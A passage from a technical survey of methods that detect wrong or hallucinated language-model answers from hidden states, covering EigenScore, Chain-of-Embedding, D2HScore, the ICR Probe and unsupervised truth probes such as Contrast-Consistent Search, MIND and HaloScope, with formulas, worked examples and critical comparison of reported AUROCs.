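The effective rank corresponds only loosely to the effective number of distinct meanings, which is how Wang, Wei and colleagues interpret it. When asked for whom the temple of Vesta was built, Mistral-7B answered either "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta", and the effective rank was 1.71 even though both answers mean the same thing. The effective rank can also be nearly the same for right and wrong answers. It was 2.82 for a question that Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly with "french", and 2.86 for one where the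 model wrongly located the sphenoid bone in the brain.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, strongly affects all these measures of disagreement. On Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC for effective rank was 0.77 to 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. It fell to 0.68 at 0.1, where samples are mostly the same even when the model is uncertain, and to 0.64 at 2, where samples probably start to vary even on questions the model can reliably answer.

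### Spread within a single answer

Sriramanan and colleagues wanted to avoid sampling altogether. Their Hidden Score, part of *LLM-Check*, uses nearly the same formula as EigenScore, but each vector represents a token instead of an answer. For a text of m tokens, including the prompt, with hidden states as the columns of a matrix H:

$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

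A high score means that the tokens' hidden states point in many different directions. This differs from disagreement between answers, since a model that gives the same answer every time can still write a sentence whose words have very different vectors.

With Llama-2-7B on FAVA, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.58 and EigenScore had 0.59. The comparison does not test EigenScore as Chen and colleagues designed it, because GPT-3 rather than Llama-2-7B wrote the sampled answers. On RAGTruth, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama-2-7B's own summaries and 0.54 to 0.62 for other models' summaries.

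Researchers disagree on whether high or low scores indicate an error. Sriramanan and colleagues associate high scores with false text, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats low scores on its version of the measure as a sign of error.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested what the Hidden Score responds to. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short answers built from a template, which let them change one property at a time. For the largest numerical errors, the score's AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. When they mixed the three subjects, it was 0.57, because scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. These results are from the best layer in each case, and choosing that layer requires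 labels.

The score was much better at detecting answers to the wrong question, with an AUROC of 0.94 across all subjects. For responses that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, the AUROC was 0.03, so these obviously bad responses nearly always scored lower than good ones. Repeated text probably produces similar token vectors, which shrink the determinant as repeated answers do in EigenScore.

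Yeats and colleagues removed most of the difference between subjects by changing the number in each answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and comparing the original's score with the scores of the altered versions. For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC on the mixed set from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires finding the exact answer in the text and knowing how to alter it, which is much easier for a number than for an explanation.

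*D-Score* (2026) also uses the hidden states of a single text, but estimates how many directions they occupy. It argues that false content adds "conflict directions". Wang, Wei and colleagues had less success measuring spread within one answer. The effective rank across neighbouring layers was about 1.9 for nearly every response, with an AUROC of about 0.57. They suggest that the randomness of sampling hides the model's lack of knowledge within any one response, but describe their mathematical argument for this as heuristic.

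### Weak results on mathematics

EigenScore's original tests used mostly short answers. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Chain-of-Embedding score, tested EigenScore on seven instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. On two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, EigenScore's AUROC averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.36 on Qwen1.5-7B to 0.63 on Qwen2-7B. Perplexity averaged 0.65.

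They attribute this to the hidden states. EigenScore relies on vectors that represent meaning, and they cite earlier work showing that such vectors are often inaccurate for mathematics. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain an AUROC of 0.36. If the vectors contained only noise, the AUROC would be about 0.5, but on this model EigenScore ranked correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order more often than not.

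Using the last token may also matter. The last token of a one-word answer is usually part of the answer, but the last token of a page of working may be a full stop or part of a stock phrase. The similarity between the vectors may then depend more on how the solutions end than on whether they agree. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

EigenScore was also weak outside mathematics. In the same experiments, its mean AUROC was 0.52 on reasoning, 0.52 on general knowledge and 0.59 on reading comprehension. Perplexity did little better, with 0.55, 0.55 and 0.59.

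### The cost of sampling

Generating the extra answers takes up almost all of EigenScore's running time. Chen and colleagues found that clipping and computing the score took only 0.06 seconds per question. Generating ten answers together takes less than ten times as long as generating one, because the hardware can work on them in parallel. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' tests, generating ten short answers and computing their scores took 9.5 seconds per question.

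Longer texts take much more time. On the FAVA passages, Sriramanan and colleagues measured an average of 97.6 seconds for EigenScore and 2.7 seconds for the Hidden Score at all 32 layers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one GSM8K solution from Llama 3 8B took about 12.6 seconds, so ten solutions generated one after another would take about two minutes. Using fewer samples saves time but lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that performance on Natural Questions improved up to about 15 samples and then levelled off.

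## Does a hidden state's path through the layers show correctness?

Chain-of-Embedding compares an answer's hidden states at successive layers, so unlike EigenScore, it needs only one answer. In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, it separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did, most clearly in mathematics. Other groups have since found smaller advantages or none, and on some models the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

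### Measuring the path

For an answer of T tokens, the method averages the tokens' vectors at each layer. In a model with L layers this gives L + 1 points, from $h_0$ for the starting vectors to $h_L$ for the last layer. Each move between neighbouring points has a length and an angle:

$$M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert, \qquad A_l = \arccos\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}$$

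The angle is measured at the origin between the two vectors, so it doesn't measure how much the path bends. A path from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (1, 2) is straight, but its angles are 45° and 18°.

Some answers start and end farther apart than others, which makes their paths longer. The first version of the score, CoE-R, corrects for this by dividing each length by the distance $M_{0L}$ from the first point to the last, and each angle by the angle $A_{0L}$ between them. It then subtracts the angles from the lengths:

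$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M_{0L}} - \frac{A_l}{A_{0L}}\right)$$

Take the path (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), which has two moves:

| Move | Length | Angle | Length and angle after scaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 1.00 | 45° | 0.45 and 0.50 | −0.05 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 2) | 1.41 | 45° | 0.63 and 0.50 | 0.13 |
| First to last point | 2.24 | 90° | | |

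The average difference, 0.04, is the CoE-R score. A straight path would score 0, because its lengths add up to the total distance and its angles to the total angle. A positive score means that the path deviates from a straight one more in distance than in angle.

The second version, CoE-C, treats each move as an arrow of length $M_l$ pointing at angle $A_l$. It lays the arrows end to end, measures how far the last tip is from the start, and divides by the number of layers. In complex numbers,

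$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\, e^{iA_l}\right|$$

In the example, both arrows point at 45°, so their combined length is 2.41 and the score is 1.21. This follows the paper's equation, which leaves the lengths unscaled. The algorithm in the paper's appendix divides the lengths by the first-to-last distance, which gives a score of 0.54. The two versions can rank answers differently because that distance varies from answer to answer.

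Wang and colleagues intended both scores to fall as the angles grow, but the angles affect CoE-C only by how much they differ from each other. If both angles in the example were 10° instead of 45°, the arrows would still line up and the score would still be 1.21. The angles also seem to matter little in practice, since CoE-C's AUROC was within 0.03 of that for step length alone in three of the four models on which Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately.

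Computing the score takes about a millisecond after the model has written its answer. It also needs little memory, because the software can keep a running total for each layer instead of storing every token's hidden states.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues used the same seven models as in their tests of EigenScore, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. For Chain-of-Embedding, each model gave one answer to each question, without random sampling. An answer counted as right if its final result exactly matched the reference. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models, with the best of ten other label-free methods for comparison:

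| Domain | Datasets | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Understanding | Belebele | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

CoE-C beats the best other method in every domain, but outside mathematics it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of pairs. In mathematics, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 on Llama 2 7B to 0.84 on Qwen2 72B.

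These values are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the distributions of right and wrong answers "do not overlap" in any domain. The statement is based on plots of average length and angle for Qwen2-7B. On the same model, CoE-C's AUROC was 0.77 in mathematics and 0.62 in knowledge. If the plots showed two separate groups, a score built from the same two features should have had an AUROC much closer to 1.

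The CoE-C score generalized better to new kinds of questions than a classifier trained on one kind. Wang and colleagues compared it on Llama 3 8B with ITI, a method trained on labelled data from TruthfulQA. ITI did better on TruthfulQA itself, scoring 0.83 to CoE-C's 0.75. On GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, ITI scored between 0.46 and 0.48, no better than guessing, while CoE-C scored 0.71, 0.75 and 0.60.

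### Tests by other groups

*CoT-Kinetics* (2025) tested both scores on four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. These are the mean AUROCs, calculated from its results for each model:

| Dataset | Output entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| TheoremQA | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
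| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Chain-of-Embedding was ahead only on GSM8K. On MMLU, CoE-C scored 0.64 in both papers, but output entropy scored 0.72 here and 0.55 in the original tests. So the lead that Wang and colleagues reported on knowledge questions was at least partly because entropy did badly on their models.

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested the method on one of these four models, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to 0.65 on questions about social situations. Its average over six datasets was 0.59, within 0.01 of the average for output entropy. A linear probe trained on labels scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the same datasets.

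### When the score points the wrong way

The rule that hidden states travel farther and turn less when the answer is right came from labelled answers by Qwen2-7B. It fails badly on Qwen1.5-7B, the preceding model in the same family. CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38 for that model in mathematics, which means it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found this reversal, reporting an AUROC of 0.43 for the same model on GSM8K.

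The angles must be responsible, because step length alone scored 0.75 for Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics, and CoE-C, which barely depends on the angles, scored 0.77. Wang and colleagues conclude that CoE-C is the more robust version. Their proof shows that lengthening one arrow moves the end of the chain by at most the added length, so a single abnormally long step can't raise CoE-C by more than it would raise a plain average of the lengths. The proof covers only unusual values within one answer, so it doesn't show that longer paths go with right answers in other models.

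CoE-C can also reverse. On GSM8K with R1-LLaMA-70B, *CoT-Kinetics* reports an AUROC of 0.36 for CoE-C and 0.62 for CoE-R, the opposite of the pattern on Qwen1.5-7B. A user can't avoid the problem by always choosing the same version, and would need marked answers to notice it, as with HalluShift's reversal on HaluBench.

### Deliberate thinking or answer length?

Wang and colleagues based their hypothesis on a theory from psychology that people think either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately, and that deliberate thinking is more likely to be correct. By analogy, they expected a model's wrong answers to take a more direct path through the layers.

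The analogy is loose because a model applies the same layers in the same order to every token, so a longer path doesn't mean that the model spent longer on the answer. The findings also fit the analogy only partly. Hidden states for wrong answers covered less distance but turned through larger angles, which is hard to describe as a more direct route.

The larger angles and shorter paths of wrong answers could both have a simpler explanation, which is that their averaged vectors were smaller. The paper reports that these vectors were closer to the origin in the middle layers. A sideways step of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45°, but turns a vector of length 10 by only 6°, so shorter vectors would produce larger angles. A path that doesn't go as far from the origin would also tend to be shorter.

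That size depends partly on how many tokens go into the average. Suppose that every token's vector has a shared part of length c and an individual part of length s, and that the individual parts are unrelated to each other. The averaged vector then has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s^2}{T}}$$

With c = 1 and s = 3, this is 1.38 for an answer of 10 tokens and 1.04 for one of 100. Models often write more when a problem is hard, so wrong answers could have smaller averages just because they are longer. Dividing by the first-to-last distance may cancel some of this effect, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel all of it. The original comparison did not include answer length among its ten methods, so the published results can't show whether length explains the difference.

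Unfinished answers could also contribute to the results. Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 2,048 tokens, and an answer without a final result almost always counts as wrong. Llama 3 8B on MATH had the largest share of unfinished answers, at 6.5%. If half of its answers were wrong, a score that separated out only the unfinished ones and ranked the rest at random would have an AUROC of 0.57. This is too low to explain the results in mathematics, but it is as high as the best competing methods reached on reasoning and knowledge.

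Format may matter in the same way, because the prompts asked for a last line such as "Answer: B" and the grading relied on it. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a related problem for trained detectors, whose inputs contain information about the answer's wording as well as its correctness. It measures this by testing how much of the wording a regression can recover from those inputs. A single number like CoE-C can't contain much information about wording, but it can easily reflect length or format.

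### Spread within layers and movement between them

Ding and colleagues object that averaging over all the tokens gives "the" as much weight as the answer itself. Their training-free score, D2HScore, combines two measurements, dispersion and drift. Dispersion is the average distance of the tokens' hidden states from their centre, computed at each layer and then averaged over the layers. Drift resembles the step length in Chain-of-Embedding, but each layer's average includes only the tokens that the answer's last token attends to most. The method puts both measurements on a common scale, weights them equally, and treats high values as signs of a correct answer.

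This direction conflicts with the Hidden Score in *LLM-Check*, which treats widely differing token vectors as a sign of error. Drift can also be large because the method chooses the important tokens separately at every layer. If the choice switches from "capital" to "Sydney", the average can jump even if neither token's hidden state has changed much.

On Llama 3.1 8B and GSM8K, dispersion alone had an AUROC of 0.74 and drift alone had 0.76. The combined score, D2HScore, beat both versions of Chain-of-Embedding in most tests, but the margin varied widely. For a distilled Qwen 7B reasoning model on TheoremQA, D2HScore had an AUROC of 0.76 and CoE-R had 0.52. For Llama 2 7B, the difference on GSM8K was less than 0.01, and on MMLU CoE-R did better than D2HScore (0.62 versus 0.60).

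The highest results warrant caution. For a distilled Llama 8B reasoning model, D2HScore reached 0.93 on MMLU and 0.98 on Belebele, but output entropy also reached 0.89 and 0.93 in the same tests. *CoT-Kinetics* reported only 0.72 for entropy with the same model on MMLU, where the model got about 79% of the questions right. The precision–recall results of Ding and colleagues suggest that it got fewer than half right in the D2HScore test. Many of its answers there may have been unfinished or in the wrong format, which would make the wrong answers unusually easy for any method to spot.

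### When each token settles

*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) follows each token separately. At every layer, it computes the cosine similarity $s_l$ between the token's hidden state and its final one, which approaches 1 as the token nears its final state. On examples from CoQA, when the model was confident, the similarity was steadier in early layers and rose faster afterwards.

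To turn this into a score, the method smooths the curve of similarities and finds its sharpest bend, at a layer τ no earlier than the tenth. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ, and the convergence score is their average rise per layer after τ. The method adds the two with equal weights, then combines the tokens' scores, weighting each token by the attention it gets from the last token. The attention weights come from a head chosen because it spreads its attention widely, and choosing it requires only unlabelled text.

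The convergence score is simpler than it looks. The rises between neighbouring layers add up to the total rise, and the similarity at the last layer is always 1, so

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l - s_{l-1}) = \frac{1 - s_\tau}{L - \tau}$$

The score doesn't depend on whether the token approached its final state smoothly or unevenly after the bend. It can also be higher for tokens that converge late, although the method is based on the observation that confident tokens settle early. For example, in a model with 32 layers, a token that has already reached a similarity of 0.9 at a bend in layer 20 gets 0.1/12, or about 0.01, while a token that is still at 0.4 at a bend in layer 28 gets 0.6/4, or 0.15.

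This may be why the parts work so poorly separately. For Qwen 7B on CoQA, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.51 and the convergence score 0.47, but together they reached 0.77. Two nearly useless scores can combine into a useful one if their errors cancel. That could happen here because moving the bend changes both scores, but such a large gain is surprising. The choice of head doesn't explain the gain, since replacing the attention weights with a plain average lowered the combined AUROC only to 0.75.

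The combined score had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84 across four question-answering datasets and six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It beat semantic entropy and the other methods tested in every case, usually by a few hundredths. On GSM8K it scored 0.71 for both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for semantic entropy. With Qwen 7B, it took about one hour to process a dataset, while a method that samples several answers took about 25 hours. The comparison did not include Chain-of-Embedding, so it doesn't show which of the two ways of following the layers is better.

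### Correcting for difficulty

A hard question might change a hidden state's path even when the model answers it correctly. Bi, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose GeoR, a method meant to remove this effect, in *The Geometry of Reasoning*. GeoR measures how far the hidden states move between layers and how that movement changes, then adjusts the result using the cross-entropy of the reasoning, a measure based on token probabilities. Bi and colleagues report that GeoR beat existing methods across eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks.

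*CoT-Kinetics*, an earlier paper by the same team, combines movement, curvature and output entropy in a very similar score, but averages the hidden states over the reasoning without the final answer. Comparing that score with entropy alone gives some idea of where the gains come from. On the four smaller reasoning models, its mean AUROC on GSM8K was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for entropy. Its lead on the other four datasets was between 0.004 and 0.013, so the path through the layers added useful information on school mathematics but almost none on the other datasets.

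For R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, movement and curvature each scored 0.74 alone, and all three parts together scored 0.76. Including the final answer's tokens in the average lowered the combined score to 0.71. The conclusion of a long solution mostly repeats what the model has already worked out, so including it may dilute the signal from the reasoning. *CoRE* (2025) follows the hidden states from one reasoning step to the next instead of from layer to layer.

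### Which part of the layer caused the change

None of these scores separates movement caused by attention from movement caused by the feed-forward step. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difference with the ICR score. At each layer, the method takes the change in a token's hidden state and measures how strongly this change points towards the hidden state of each token in the context. A softmax turns these values into shares that sum to 1. The method compares the shares with the token's attention weights, averaged over all heads, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

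Suppose two context tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If their shares of the change in the hidden state are also 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0, which suggests that the change follows attention. If their shares are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.37, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the feed-forward step contributed more. The score measures that contribution only indirectly, because a feed-forward step could also push the hidden state towards the tokens that attention picked out.

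Computing the ICR score needs no labels. For Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at ten layers and peaked at 0.77 at layer 11, but identifying the best layer required labels. The ICR Probe avoids choosing a layer by feeding every layer's average score to a small neural network, though training that network also requires answers labelled right or wrong. On the same model and dataset, the probe's AUROC was 0.80, only 0.03 higher than the best single layer's.

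Across three models and four datasets, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.84. It beat SAPLMA, a supervised probe that uses the hidden states themselves, in 10 of 12 cases, although it has fewer than 16,000 parameters and SAPLMA has about 110,000. On datasets not used in training, its AUROC was at least 0.66. A few dozen numbers describing how a hidden state changes can thus keep much of the information that a trained classifier needs, where the hidden state itself has several thousand.

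## Can a truth detector be fitted to unlabelled data?

A fixed formula like Chain-of-Embedding can score wrong answers above right ones on a new model, and a trained readout like the ICR Probe needs answers labelled right or wrong. Fitting a detector to unlabelled text might avoid both problems. The best-known attempt, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), beat ordinary prompting by a few percentage points of accuracy when it appeared in 2022. Later tests showed that it tends to find the most prominent difference in the hidden states, which is often not truth. Other methods train on guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, so they depend on how good the guesses are.

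### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns and colleagues call the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question a contrast pair. Exactly one version is right. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", it is the "No" version. The method records the hidden state at the last token of each version.

The texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, the method averages the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. If a coordinate is 5 in every "Yes" text and −5 in every "No" text, it becomes 0 in both. A coordinate that is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones still separates the two, as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

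A probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

$$p = \sigma(\theta\cdot x + b)$$

Here x is the hidden state after the subtraction, θ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The method looks for a θ and b that make the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1 without both being one half. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

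$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency and the second confidence:

| Pair | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The undecided pair is perfectly consistent, so without the confidence term a probe could assign 0.5 to every statement. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. To answer a question, the detector averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives 0.9 for the good pair.

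The confidence term favours probabilities near 0 but not near 1. A pair with both probabilities at 0.1 therefore has a loss of only 0.65, although it is as inconsistent as the pair with both at 0.9. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this by including $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ in the minimum, which makes both losses 0.65.

Neither version of the loss determines which end of the direction means "true". If the good pair's probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, its loss would still be 0.01, but the detector would give the opposite answer. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end means "true", but they suggest that a combined statement could replace the labels. If the detector puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then makes a false statement,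 so the group it falls into must be the false one. Burns and colleagues present this method as possible in principle, and it works only if the model can judge the combined statement.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on labels. CCS beat prompting on T5, 71.5% to 58.8%, but was two points worse on RoBERTa. Four of the datasets ask for the sentiment of a review or the topic of a text, so a "true" answer in those datasets is one that names the right category.

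CCS was meant to find knowledge that a model's output doesn't reveal. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested this by putting absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With this prefix, the accuracy of prompting UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that CCS works as intended, but the prefix had little effect on most other models. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the drop may have been due more to the presence of a prefix than to its answers being false.

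A simpler method reached 70.1% accuracy, so the loss added only about one percentage point. This method takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component.

### Other features fit the loss equally well

The argument for CCS was that truth is consistent in this way and few other features are. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can fit the loss perfectly. For example, a detector could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for every question with an even number of words, and do the reverse for the rest. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that replacing p with 1 − p for any set of questions leaves the corrected loss unchanged. Any detector can therefore be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing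 its loss.

These proofs don't show that CCS would learn such a property in practice. Its probe can use only one direction in the hidden states, and there may be no direction that corresponds to the number of words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real data and checked what the method found.

One experiment tested whether CCS could tell if film reviews were positive. It added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each contrast pair. In 50 runs on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the runs instead sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

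Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distractor, another person's opinion. They inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A T5 model trained to follow instructions was less affected, and they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result. They point out that the direction might only show whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the last word of the text, rather than represent her opinion.

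In a third experiment, the prompt showed examples in which Alice deliberately gave the wrong topic for any text about a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her opinion on the text in question. In almost half of the runs on Chinchilla, CCS gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for new texts about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. The simpler principal-component method kept its high accuracy.

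A logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict their writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns suggested in 2022 that features with this consistency would be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model might represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

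### Repairs

One fix is to remove distractors before fitting the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original subtraction removes only the most prominent difference, which is between "Yes" and "No", and that the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The method groups similar hidden states and normalises each group separately. If the "Banana" texts form one group and the "Shed" texts another, the added word no longer varies within a group, so CCS can't use it. A distractor that doesn't produce separate groups would remain.

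*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examines what each term of the CCS loss does. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, training with the confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, close to the full method, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, which helps explain why CCS finds whatever feature is prominent.

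They replaced the loss with a single quantity. For a direction n of length 1, one version minimises

$$\sum_i (n\cdot x_i^+)(n\cdot x_i^-)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two hidden states in pair i. A pair at 2 and −2 along the direction contributes −4, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.01, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes 4. The best direction therefore puts the two texts far apart on opposite sides. It is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the pairs, so a computer can find it directly, without a random starting point. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points. The new method scored 82%.

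The method can still find the wrong feature. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The top-ranked direction scored only 53% there, because it mostly separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second-ranked direction scored 70%. The eigenvalues can help detect this problem without labels, since one is usually much larger than the rest when a dataset isolates a single contrast. But that contrast could still be Alice's opinion, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to learn that COPA's second direction was better.

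### Tests on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, the principal-component method and several ways of prompting on data chosen to resemble real use. On school mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On LIAR, a set of political claims, they asked whether each claim was factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its factual correctness.

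Real data may also contain very few errors. CCS did much worse when all the mathematics solutions used for fitting were correct than with an even mix of correct and incorrect ones. This makes sense because "Yes" is then always right, so subtracting the average removes the signal for truth along with the effect of the last word. When all the solutions were incorrect, CCS did about as well as with the even mix, or better, though by the same reasoning it should have done just as badly as with only correct ones. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising.

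They also looked for malicious computer commands after fitting on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. None of the unsupervised methods had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Combining CCS with such easy labels, or combining many unsupervised probes, helped in some tests but not reliably.

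Some questions have no factual answer. When mathematics solutions were mixed with political opinions, the detectors were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

Methods that use a model's predictions instead of its hidden states also depend on how prominent the target concept is. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing because nothing in the task description pointed to the sun.

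### Training on guessed labels

Pseudo-labels specify which answers count as true, so a detector trained on them doesn't have the problem of choosing a direction. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MIND, which gets its pseudo-labels from Wikipedia. MIND cuts an article off just before a name or other entity and has the model continue. If the continuation starts with the original entity, MIND labels it correct. If the entity doesn't appear at all, MIND labels it a hallucination. A small neural network then learns to predict these labels from the final-layer hidden state of the last token.

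MIND can label true statements as hallucinations. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, give the example of a continuation that correctly says Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal. MIND labels it a hallucination because the Wikipedia article named something else at that point. The network may therefore partly learn how predictable the next name in a Wikipedia article is.

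Su and colleagues report that MIND beat existing detectors on HELM, a set of sentences that six models wrote and people checked. The sentences continue Wikipedia articles, so the test closely resembles MIND's training data. In three tests by Srey and colleagues, including one on HELM, MIND's accuracy was between 51% and 54%. However, MIND was designed to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, and these tests used those of a different model that read it.

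*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering many kinds of text, replaces MIND's pseudo-labels with real labels because the pseudo-labels are tied to the setting they came from. So the results it reports for MIND are for a supervised probe.

HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, gets its pseudo-labels from the shape of the data. It subtracts the average hidden state from each answer's hidden state f, then finds the k directions $v_j$ in which the answers vary most. The score of an answer is

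$$\zeta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f\cdot v_j)^2$$

where the singular value $\sigma_j$ is larger for directions with more variation. Suppose there are two directions with singular values of 3 and 1. An answer at 2 along the first and 1 along the second scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 1)/2 = 6.5, while an answer at 0.5 and 1 scores 0.88. With a cut-off between these scores, HaloScope would label the first answer false and the second true. The assumption is that most answers are true and cluster near the centre. If most were false, the true answers might be the ones farther out.

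On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, HaloScope had AUROCs of 0.79 on TruthfulQA, 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on CoQA. Training the same kind of detector on real labels raised the TruthfulQA figure only slightly, to 0.81. But HaloScope used labels to choose the layer, and adding up the scores of all layers instead lowered its AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.66.

Other researchers obtained much lower results on answers based on supplied documents. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, measured AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.57 for HaloScope on questions and summaries from RAGTruth. On SQuAD, HaloScope scored 0.67 with LLaMA-2-7B and 0.92 with Mistral-7B.

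### Distance between the prompt and the answer

Oblovatny and colleagues propose a method of their own for such answers. They treat the prompt's tokens as one cloud of vectors and the answer's tokens as another, and expect the clouds to be farther apart when the answer contains unsupported material. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones:

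$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{prompt},\text{prompt}) + \overline{k}(\text{answer},\text{answer}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{prompt},\text{answer})$$

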